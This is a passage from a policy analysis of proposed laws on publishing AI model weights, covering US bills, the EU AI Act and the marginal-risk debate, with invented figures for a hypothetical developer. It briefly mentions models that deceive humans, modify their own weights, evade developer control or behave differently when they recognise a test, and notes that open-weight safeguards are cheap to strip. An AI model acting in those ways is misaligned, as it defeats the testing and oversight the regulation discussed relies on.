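A bill from the following year, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, uses the same threshold but puts the Energy Department in charge. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, developers would have to take part in the department's testing programme and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Fines for refusing would start at $1 million a day. With the weights, officials could remove a model's safeguards and see what it could do without them, which is the most informative test for a model that its developer intends to publish.

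### The Sanders–Casar ban and charter

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing regime run by a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, states that no person or entity may "develop or deploy" superintelligence. It defines superintelligence by capability, as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

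Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause and the licensing rules cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Work on these systems would stop at once and could resume only when the department had a full staff and had written its rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, and each system would need its own clearance. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a requirement to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

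Neither the sponsors' summary nor Roll Call's coverage mentions weights, open models or publication. Publishing a model's weights is deployment in the ordinary sense, and a law this strict about chatbots would be very strange if it let companies give the same models away. So Alder should assume that it would need approval to publish weights. Whether it actually would depends on how the bill defines deployment, and the sponsors' summary doesn't include a definition.

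Alder would probably need a charter anyway, because it built the model. It's less clear who else would need one. A company that charged customers to use Alder's weights would presumably be selling advanced AI, and so would need its own charter. A volunteer who kept a free copy online would be neither building nor selling advanced AI, and so might not need one.

The pause might also affect existing models, because the sponsors mention no exemption for them like the one in the Center's draft. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and people all over the world have its weights. If fine-tuning counts as development, adapting it would be illegal until the department was ready. People could still adapt DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which fall below the threshold, even though both are newer and score higher on many tests.

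Two other parts of the bill would burden open models more than hosted ones, however it defines deployment. Under the phrase "can easily be modified", a regulator assessing an open model would have to consider everything that strangers might do to it, including attaching new tools or combining several copies. The department would also have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which it could not do once the weights were public.

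The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, the bill bans systems that display them, and they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters a good deal to Alder. A capable model running as an agent on a private computer can write and run a program that fine-tunes its own weights, because the files are on the same machine, whereas a hosted model normally has no access to its weights. If Roll Call's account is right, publishing a model's weights could itself give the model a banned characteristic.

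Individuals who violate or try to get around the ban or the pause face up to 20 years in prison. Companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves the company and permanently ends its business. The Associated Press (2026), in *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

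### California's duty without a licence

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have let Alder publish model weights without seeking approval if it first took reasonable care.

According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill covers models that require more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs. Alder's successor meets both conditions. Before using or releasing it, Alder would have to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty biological attack or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Alder would also have to take "reasonable care" to prevent such harms, and could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" remained.

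Open-source developers worried most about the requirement that developers of covered models be able to perform a "full shutdown", because nobody can shut down weights that other people have downloaded. According to the summary, the duty applied only to copies "controlled by the developer", so Alder would have to be able to switch off only its own machines. Under the Center's draft, however, Alder would lose points for copies it couldn't shut down.

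Despite that concession, Alder was still responsible for those copies, because its duty of reasonable care extended to "covered model derivatives", which included both copies and modified versions. Alder's safety tests had to account for somebody modifying the model to make it more dangerous. Another person became responsible for a modified version only after spending more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning it. Removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that. If a stranger stripped Alder's safeguards and used the model in an attack, a court could therefore ask whether Alder should have foreseen this and kept the weights private.

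The bill gave Alder a defence based on marginal risk. Its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that was already reasonably accessible to an ordinary person, and judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have done the same without Alder's help. In answering that, a court might have counted models that other companies had already published, which would have favoured whoever published second. S. 5616 leaves such models out of its baseline whenever they are above 10^26.

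Enforcement was also much milder than in the federal proposals, with no criminal penalties. California's Attorney General could sue for damages or ask a court to order a developer to stop, but could seek fines for most violations only if they caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Developers had to hire outside auditors and publish their safety plans, which might have given the Attorney General some warning of a reckless release. But they had up to 30 days after releasing a model to submit its statement of compliance, and a court order could not recover weights that were already public.

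A duty of care therefore restricts developers less when they are confident in their tests. Nobody would have told Alder in advance that its release was reasonable. A cautious company might have kept a harmless model private to avoid a lawsuit, while a reckless one could have published a dangerous model and faced liability only later, when it might have been unable to pay. In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that the bill singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

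### The Senate talks and the bills of December 2026

In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were discussing a law that would combine a duty of care with a government veto. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that companies would have to design their models to prevent "catastrophic risks" and that the government could block the release of models it deemed unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

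*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators had published no text by 14 September. None of these reports mentions open weights. A power to block "release" would naturally cover publishing them. But Rozen reported that the law would apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities, and named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them. The best open-weight models are some months behind. If "most advanced" means the current frontier, the law might never apply to a typical open release. If it means a fixed level of ability, open models would reach it within a year or so.

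The courts would matter more for open weights than for anything else in the draft. A judge who thinks a company has a good case can sometimes suspend a government order until the trial. If a judge suspended an order against Alder, Alder could publish the next day and the trial would be pointless. A law meant to cover open weights would need to keep the order in force until the case was over, or at least require judges to consider that publication is permanent.

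The talks then stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, his Democratic counterpart in the negotiations, said the committee would not act before the November election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Other members of Congress have since gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two new proposals alongside a revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing much of the checking. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That fits ARI's complaint that officials were stopping releases without published criteria. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican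 in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Their account doesn't mention open weights in either bill. Both bills would regulate release, so they probably cover publishing weights, but adding a sentence like the one in S. 5616 would remove the doubt.

Timing is a bigger weakness in the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. An emergency order could stop a planned publication if officials heard about it in time, but it would have no effect on weights that were already public. If open models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, developers could publish the weights of models as capable as today's leading hosted ones before the safety standards took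 effect.

All the pending bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### What each design means for a developer

In the table, a permit covers an activity, such as building a model or possessing its weights, while approval before deployment covers one release. Several proposals combine designs, so they appear more than once.

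In practice, the proposals often differ in who loses when officials do nothing. An understaffed agency would hold up every release under a permit system but let every release through under S. 5616. Under a duty of care, agency delay wouldn't matter because Alder wouldn't need approval to release.

| Design | Proposals | Who decides | What it does to a developer that wants to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
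| Outright ban | Gladstone's proposed ban on publishing powerful models' weights | Congress, with an agency setting the limits on computation | It may host the model with permission but may not publish it |
| Outright ban | Sanders–Casar, for superintelligence | Congress, with the new department enforcing the ban | It may not build the model, so it has nothing to publish |
| Permit | The Center's 2024 draft; the Sanders–Casar charter | A federal agency or department | It needs permission well before release, and under the Center's draft so does everyone who downloads the weights |
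| Approval before deployment | The Center's 2025 bill; Sanders–Casar; the MONITOR Act | A federal office or department, often relying on outside auditors | It must wait for a yes, assuming that publication counts as deployment or release |
| Approval before deployment, in the weaker form of a veto | S. 5616; the Senate draft; the SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Department or another part of the government, with an appeal to the courts in the Senate draft | It may publish unless an official says no, after any required tests |
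| Duty of care | SB 1047; part of the Senate draft | The developer first, and a court if something goes wrong | It may publish when it judges the risk reasonable, and may have to defend that judgement after a disaster |

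## The marginal-risk argument for open release

In its drafts, the Center for AI Policy judges a model mainly by its absolute risk, the danger it poses given what it can do. Supporters of open release usually want regulators to look at marginal risk, the danger the model adds to what already exists. If a student can already find the recipe for a poison in a library, a model that repeats it adds little risk, however alarming the recipe is.

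Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a method in February 2024. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but several worked at organisations that publish open models, including Meta and EleutherAI. The group thought people were failing to address each other's arguments because each side was making a different comparison. For example, some researchers had shown that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, and critics had replied that the same information was on the internet. Both statements can be true, but a regulator can't learn from either one how much danger the model adds.

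### The six steps

The method adapts threat modelling from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps, shown here for scam emails tailored to a particular victim.

1. Identify the threat. "AI could help criminals" is too vague. The analyst has to name the misuse, the people who would attempt it and their resources, such as a lone fraudster who writes to a bank's employees.
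2. Establish the existing risk. Fraudsters wrote such emails long before they had language models.
3. List the existing defences. Email services filter out suspicious messages, and fraud is already a crime.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. A filter may catch a scam whether a person or a model wrote it, in which case the model adds less than it seems to. But a flood of convincing emails might overwhelm the defences.
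5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Companies can improve their filters, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the danger, but not that the studies were wrong. They left out AI takeover scenarios, which they considered speculative.

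They then worked through two cases themselves and got opposite answers. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. A hosted model would not obviously be safer either, because its developer can't easily tell a criminal's request from a security researcher's.

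"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but an open image model fine-tuned on one person's photographs lets someone with no skill make them. Developers of hosted models can block such requests. Open models that can produce these images run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can realistically withdraw them. A marginal-risk assessment can therefore count against open release when there is evidence of added risk.

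The first of these verdicts is now old, and it was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers. AI models have become far better at finding software flaws since early 2024, so anyone relying on it today would have to redo the analysis.

### One release, three baselines

Marginal risk is a difference between two expected harms:

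marginal risk = E(harm with the release) − E(harm under the baseline)

To calculate expected harm, E, analysts multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and add the results. The baseline is the situation they compare the release with, and the choice of baseline can change the answer completely.

Suppose Alder's new model can guide an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus, and a rival has already published the weights of an equally capable model. If Alder publishes too, the chance of a biological attack by amateurs is 0.40% a year. An attack would kill 10,000 people on average, so the expected harm is 40 deaths a year. These figures are invented.

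| Baseline | Yearly chance of an attack | Expected deaths a year | Marginal risk of Alder's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and textbooks only | 0.10% | 10 | 30 |
| Web search plus hosted models with safeguards | 0.16% | 16 | 24 |
| Everything now available, including the rival's weights | 0.39% | 39 | 1 |

Only the last row measures the effect of Alder's own decision. The first row measures the total change since before capable AI models existed, and the rival caused most of that change. If Alder had published first, its release would have added 23 deaths a year to the hosted baseline and the rival's would have added 1, even though the two models are equally dangerous.

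The middle row depends on how well the hosted models' safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, since users can often get around its safeguards. If most would-be attackers could do so, the chance of an attack under that baseline might be 0.30%, and Alder's release would add 10 deaths instead of 24.

The baseline set by existing open models can change quickly. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology before publishing its weights in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier hosted model, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. On this test, another equally capable open model would have added almost nothing to what people could already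 download. Yet the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the absolute level of capability was still concerning.

Marginal risk also has a practical advantage. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that absolute risk is very hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence to go on. An analyst may be able to show that a model makes an attack easier without knowing how likely the attack already was. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an attempt to estimate both, in which analysts first use historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk without language models, then estimate how much the models add. This works less well for the risk that people lose control of an AI system, which has no earlier version to serve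 as a baseline.

### The NTIA's advice in 2024

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to report on open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration handled the report and received 332 public comments. In July 2024 it published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which uses the concept of marginal risk throughout.

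The agency set three conditions for a risk to count as marginal. The risk has to be greater with open weights than with hosted models. It has to be greater than the risk from non-AI technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models. And it has to come from future releases, beyond the risk from weights already public.

In effect, the NTIA combined the three baselines, and a release has to exceed all of them. The third condition applies to policies that would restrict publication, since a restriction can do little about weights that people already have. On this test, Alder's release would add only one expected death a year. But the NTIA also said that this "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe ones exist, and that the government should manage the risks of both.

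The agency concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It preferred monitoring because a ban would certainly have harmed researchers and smaller companies, and would also have cut off much of the evidence needed to judge the risk. It also doubted that American restrictions would achieve much if other countries kept publishing weights.

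Under the monitoring the NTIA described, the government would collect evidence, including audits of the leading hosted models, whose abilities tend to appear in open models months or years later. It would compare this evidence with thresholds set in advance for each kind of risk. Once a model crossed a threshold, officials would consider acting, and they could restrict access to the weights if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Possible restrictions included requiring a license before release, allowing only hosted access, and forbidding both release and hosted access.

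An appendix illustrates this with weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If it takes a specialised doctorate and the materials come only from heavily regulated suppliers, they would do nothing. If an average adult could do it despite those regulations, they would restrict the models. In between, they might control the materials instead. If it takes a master's degree and the materials can be bought without legal restrictions, the appendix suggests restricting either the models or the materials. The NTIA offered this only as an example, but it shows that the plan could lead to restrictions on models.

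The plan leaves little time to act between a new ability appearing in a leading hosted model and appearing in an open one, a period the NTIA called the "policymaking runway." In a March 2024 submission to the agency, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) estimated this lag at roughly two years, based on the open model Mixtral 8x7B matching GPT-3.5 about 21 months after GPT-3.5's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at less than a year. Congress would struggle to write and pass a law in that time, so monitoring can work only if officials already have the power to stop a release when they detect a risk. The NTIA wanted the government to keep such options open, but it did not examine the legal authority for them in detail. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

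### Whether small risks add up

Suppose a regulator approves any release that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and ten companies each want to publish a model that adds 0.1. If the regulator compares each model with what is public at the time, all ten pass, and together they add 1 percentage point, five times the limit. If it compares each model with what was public before the first release, the first two pass and the third fails, because it would bring the total to 0.3.

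Comparing each release only with earlier ones can let total risk build up, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as a "boiling frog" problem. The report recommends deciding first how much total risk is tolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further for open weights and rejects comparison with earlier releases as a basis for new ones, partly because nobody can take the earlier ones back. Some developers of open models accept the problem too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety group Concordia AI, warns that small increases can compound even when each release looks acceptable. It calls on developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change.

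A company could also exploit the moving baseline deliberately. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out that developers can meet any limit on marginal risk by making each release a smaller step. A model that adds 0.3 points would fail the regulator's test, but three successive versions that each add 0.1 would pass.

Developers use moving baselines. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that most of their safety frameworks compare new models with existing AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean and recommends that they specify the baseline, since a regulator could hardly compare two companies' results otherwise.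 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes much the same inconsistency a year later.

According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks had referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models by October 2025. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably judge a competitor's model in this way, since it may not know what the model can do or what protections it has.

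The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warns in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that moving baselines allow "risk creep", but that the obvious remedy, a fixed baseline, could hold careful developers back while others carry on with weaker safeguards. In the example of the ten companies, the third company would be held back because of what the first two did. If the first two are abroad, an American regulator would be refusing American releases because of foreign ones it can't control.

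How much risk a refusal prevents depends on whether the models' risks add up or overlap. In the ten-company example they add up, so refusing the third model prevents 0.1 points of risk. In Alder's case they overlap almost completely, so refusing Alder prevents one expected death a year, not 30. A regulator with a fixed baseline would refuse both, even though refusing Alder prevents very little harm and denies the public any benefits of its model.

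Williams and colleagues list conditions under which a second dangerous model would leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Attackers would have to know about the first model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the last condition unlikely because models have different strengths. In the case of accidents, such as a model giving bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use the model, regardless of what other models are available.

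Even when risks overlap, an argument that is correct for each company can lead to a terrible result for everyone. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Whichever succeeds first has a 10% chance of making it safe. The overall chance of disaster is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so each developer can truthfully say that it adds only 2.88 percentage points. The commenter was defending the arithmetic of marginal risk, but agreed that it ignores the possibility of coordination.

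Williams and colleagues give a similar example from law. A worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have developed cancer even without the exposure at that owner's mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all the owners liable.

A company that can't influence its rivals can reasonably use the marginal figure to estimate the effect of its own release. But a government makes one rule for all ten companies. If it can enforce that rule, it is choosing between ten releases and two, so the relevant difference is 0.8 points, not 0.1. The marginal-risk argument is therefore strongest where the government has no power over the other releases.

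A fixed baseline also doesn't have to stop releases for good. The 2025 safety report notes that stronger defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Suppose the first two companies have used up the 0.2 points, and laboratories that sell synthetic DNA then start screening orders for dangerous sequences, cutting the yearly risk by 0.3 points. Three more models could be published before the total reached the limit again.

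### Who has to prove what

Kapoor and colleagues think governments should burden open developers heavily only with sufficient justification, and should consider further action once research has reduced the uncertainty and shown a significant marginal risk. MIRI wants the opposite default, with developers allowed to publish weights only if they can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm. It argues that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on a public that hasn't consented to them.

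These positions differ most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, as is usual with a new one. MIRI holds that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, or rule out an ability afterwards. People keep finding ways to get more out of existing models through better prompts, added tools or fine-tuning. A model that seemed harmless at release may therefore become dangerous a year later, when its developer can't withdraw it.

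Under the marginal-risk formula, missing evidence doesn't make the risk zero. If a model has a 95% chance of adding no deaths and a 5% chance of adding 1,000 a year, the expected number is 50 a year, even though the most likely number is zero. Publication is permanent, and delaying it a few months for more testing loses only those months of the model's benefits, so waiting is often worthwhile when the possible harm is this large.

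However, MIRI's standard is close to impossible to meet if developers have to rule out every dangerous ability, because by MIRI's own account nobody knows how to do that. MIRI does describe a more practical test for misuse, which a harmless model could pass. Evaluators would try to get the model's help with a dangerous task, using every feasible enhancement. If they failed, and had good reason to think they had seen the model's full abilities, the developer might treat the model as safe in that respect. MIRI trusts tests much less for AI systems that might cause harm on their own, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

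Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework can't settle whether to release a model. It can't weigh benefits against risks, count what people lose when a developer keeps a model private, or cover dangers nobody has thought of. MIRI was also concerned about what is lost when models stay private, and counted outside research as an important reason for making the models of 2024 more open. It suggested giving researchers controlled access to the more dangerous models that would follow.

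Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of choosing how to release a model, not just whether to. Z.AI took on part of the burden of proof by finishing its evaluations first.

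MIRI's other main objection is to the argument that open models have been around for years without a catastrophe. It agreed that the models of 2024 were probably not catastrophically dangerous, but thought this was mostly because they weren't capable enough. If so, their record is poor evidence about more capable models. The NTIA similarly conceded that its own report relied mostly on studies of models already released and could offer little insight into future ones.

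The best reply is that regulators can use evidence from hosted models instead of relying on the record of earlier open models. Leading hosted models usually reach a new ability first, and their developers can test them and monitor misuse while still able to withdraw them. If a hosted model gives amateurs serious help with a biological weapon, officials have good reason to block the release of an open model with the same ability, even if no earlier open model has hurt anyone. But this evidence won't exist if a developer publishes the weights of the most capable model in the world, because no hosted model will have reached the same ability first.

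## How a tiered rule can take marginal risk into account

A model's tier depends on its own training compute, test scores or abilities, but the marginal risk of publishing its weights also depends on what other people have published. That risk can fall suddenly while the model stays the same. If Alder's new model can guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus, it belongs in a high tier whatever Alder's rivals do. But publishing its weights adds far less danger if a rival's equally capable weights are already online.

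A law can use both measures, but it then has to settle which one decides when they disagree, and what counts as already available.

### Four kinds of release

The measures agree if Alder is the first to publish. The model is in a high tier and adds a lot of risk, so either rule should stop its publication. But under a tier-only rule, officials need to show only that the model has the dangerous ability. Under a marginal-risk rule, someone must also compare the model with search engines and hosted models, which takes longer. The marginal-risk rule fails here if Alder is allowed to publish before the comparison is finished.

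Publishing the weights of a high-tier model adds little risk if a rival of the developer has already published an equally capable model. A tier-only rule would still prohibit the release, while a marginal-risk rule would allow it. Allowing a single release like this is usually right, but the small added risks can build up over many releases.

It is also hard to know whether two models are equally dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, compares Anthropic's hosted model Claude Opus 4 with an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download. Anthropic flagged Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure the capabilities that worried Anthropic, so the scores don't show that R1 was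 better at virology. A regulator who treated the two models as equally dangerous might have approved the release of Opus 4's weights by mistake.

A small specialised model can be in a low tier and still add a lot of risk. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of genetic sequence, and the model is good at redesigning viruses. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than 1% of the Center for AI Policy's lowest threshold and about one part in 17,000 of the 10^26 in several other bills, so a rule based only on compute would not cover it. Jules Robins, a reader whom Mowshowitz quotes on the Center's 2024 draft, raised the related problem that a powerful model built for a narrow task may pick up broad abilities in training.

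President Biden's 2023 executive order partly addressed this with a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The laboratory's model would still fall well below it. Experts also disagree about how urgent the danger is. Özcan and colleagues compare a report from the US National Academies, which studied specialised biological design tools, with one from the RAND Corporation, which mainly studied general language models. Both found that making a biological weapon with AI still took substantial expertise. RAND was much more worried about how quickly that could change.

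In principle, a marginal-risk rule covers the laboratory's model, but only if somebody tests the model. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and no agency could compare each one with everything else available.

Most open-weight models are in a low tier and add little risk, like one that a student has fine-tuned to write better Welsh. A rule based only on tiers would let the student publish the weights without first proving that the model is harmless, while a marginal-risk rule without tiers would require that proof.

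Tiers are therefore better for choosing which models to examine, and marginal risk is better for deciding what to do with them. The tiers should also depend on a model's training data and purpose, or they will miss the laboratory's virus model. Several laws and drafts already combine tiers and marginal risk in some form, though they use very different baselines.

### Leaving out what the public can already read

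California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. A California State Assembly committee's analysis called it "much narrower" than the vetoed SB 1047. New York's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows SB 53. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and count a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

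Both also exclude risk from information publicly available in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. If a textbook describes how to grow a virus, a developer need not count the danger of its model repeating the description. But the developer can't exclude that danger because a rival's foundation model gives the same answer. The legislature defines which sources count, and the developer applies that definition when it assesses its model.

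This baseline shifts as new books, papers and websites appear. A reckless open release doesn't directly loosen it, but it might indirectly. If people post instructions written by the released model on a public website, that website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, and the next developer could rely on it. The legislatures could have prevented this by also excluding text that a foundation model wrote, although nobody can reliably tell whether a model wrote a given web page.

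The exclusion covers only information. A model that examines a photograph of a failed cell culture and explains what went wrong gives help that no textbook contains in similar form. Developers must still assess the danger of such help, which may matter more to an amateur than written instructions.

Neither law requires permission to publish weights. The exclusion affects what a developer must assess and disclose, so a mistake about the baseline produces a misleading report. Under a licensing law, the same mistake could lead to a release that cannot be undone.

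### The FRONTIER Act's two baselines

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) in July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, the Democratic representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled in Congress by 1 October.

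The July text of the FRONTIER Act repeats the exclusion in the state laws almost word for word, but changes the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's law covers a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons and covers "assistance that is not publicly available", without the words about foundation models.

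If a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that can coach an amateur through making a weapon, anyone can get that coaching for free, so it is arguably publicly available. If Alder then publishes an equally capable model, its lawyers can argue that the definition's weapons clause no longer applies. The help that a hosted chatbot gives to any paying customer might count as publicly available too. The exclusion for public information supports the opposite reading, because it does not count other models as public sources, and a court would have to reconcile the two provisions. Adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to the weapons clause would settle the question.

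The definition also limits what the government could do in an emergency. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's deployment if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But if one reckless release had already made the weapons assistance public, the Secretary might have no power to stop the next release on that ground. The Secretary could still act on other grounds, such as a model's carrying out cyberattacks without human oversight or evading its developer's control, because the bill has no availability test for those.

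When the definition covers a release, the emergency power suits open weights better than the Senate draft seemed to. A provisional order can last up to 45 days, and no court may suspend it before the Secretary issues a final order, except on constitutional grounds, so Alder could not win a quick ruling on other grounds and publish the next day. After publication, an order would bind Alder, its affiliates and people knowingly acting in concert with them, but not a stranger who had downloaded a copy.

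The bill treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if they are good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this test as the benchmark for independent assessors. Commerce would license these assessors, who would report at least every six months, and sooner if new information overturned their findings.

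A fair comparison would measure benefits and dangers against the same baseline. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, Alder's release adds little danger but also few benefits, since people can use the rival's model instead. An assessor who counted all the benefits of Alder's model but only the added danger would approve almost any release. The bill doesn't tell assessors how to avoid this mistake, though the Commerce Department's regulations could.

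Alder would not have to do this assessment, because the bill requires it only of "very large" developers, meaning those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The bill also sets no penalty for failing the comparison alone. A developer like Alder would have to publish a report about its model, but could do so at the same time as it published the weights. A company that first hosted a model and later released the weights would need a new report if the change required a new risk assessment.

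The department would review the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, including the 10^26 figure, every two years. It could raise them, but only Congress could lower them. The Center's 2024 draft did the reverse, making rules easier to tighten than to relax. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department therefore could not extend the rules to the laboratory's small virus model by regulation.

If the bill passed, its definitions might matter more than those in state laws, because the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas. Trahan's office names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws this provision is aimed at.

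### Tiers that follow the frontier

The European Union's AI Act excuses developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. Article 53(2) withdraws this exemption for models with systemic risk. Developers may still publish the weights of these models, but they must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, just as they would if they only hosted it.

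Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, whether or not people can download those models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer above that threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the argument must rest on the model's own characteristics. A rival's published weights are not a characteristic of Alder's model, so they probably wouldn't help Alder's case.

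The European Commission administers the baseline. The level set by the most advanced models rises whenever a developer builds a better one, while the compute threshold changes only when the Commission amends it. A reckless open release would rarely loosen the rule, because the most advanced models are usually hosted rather than openly released.

American officials have used a similar idea. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The administration declined to publish the framework.

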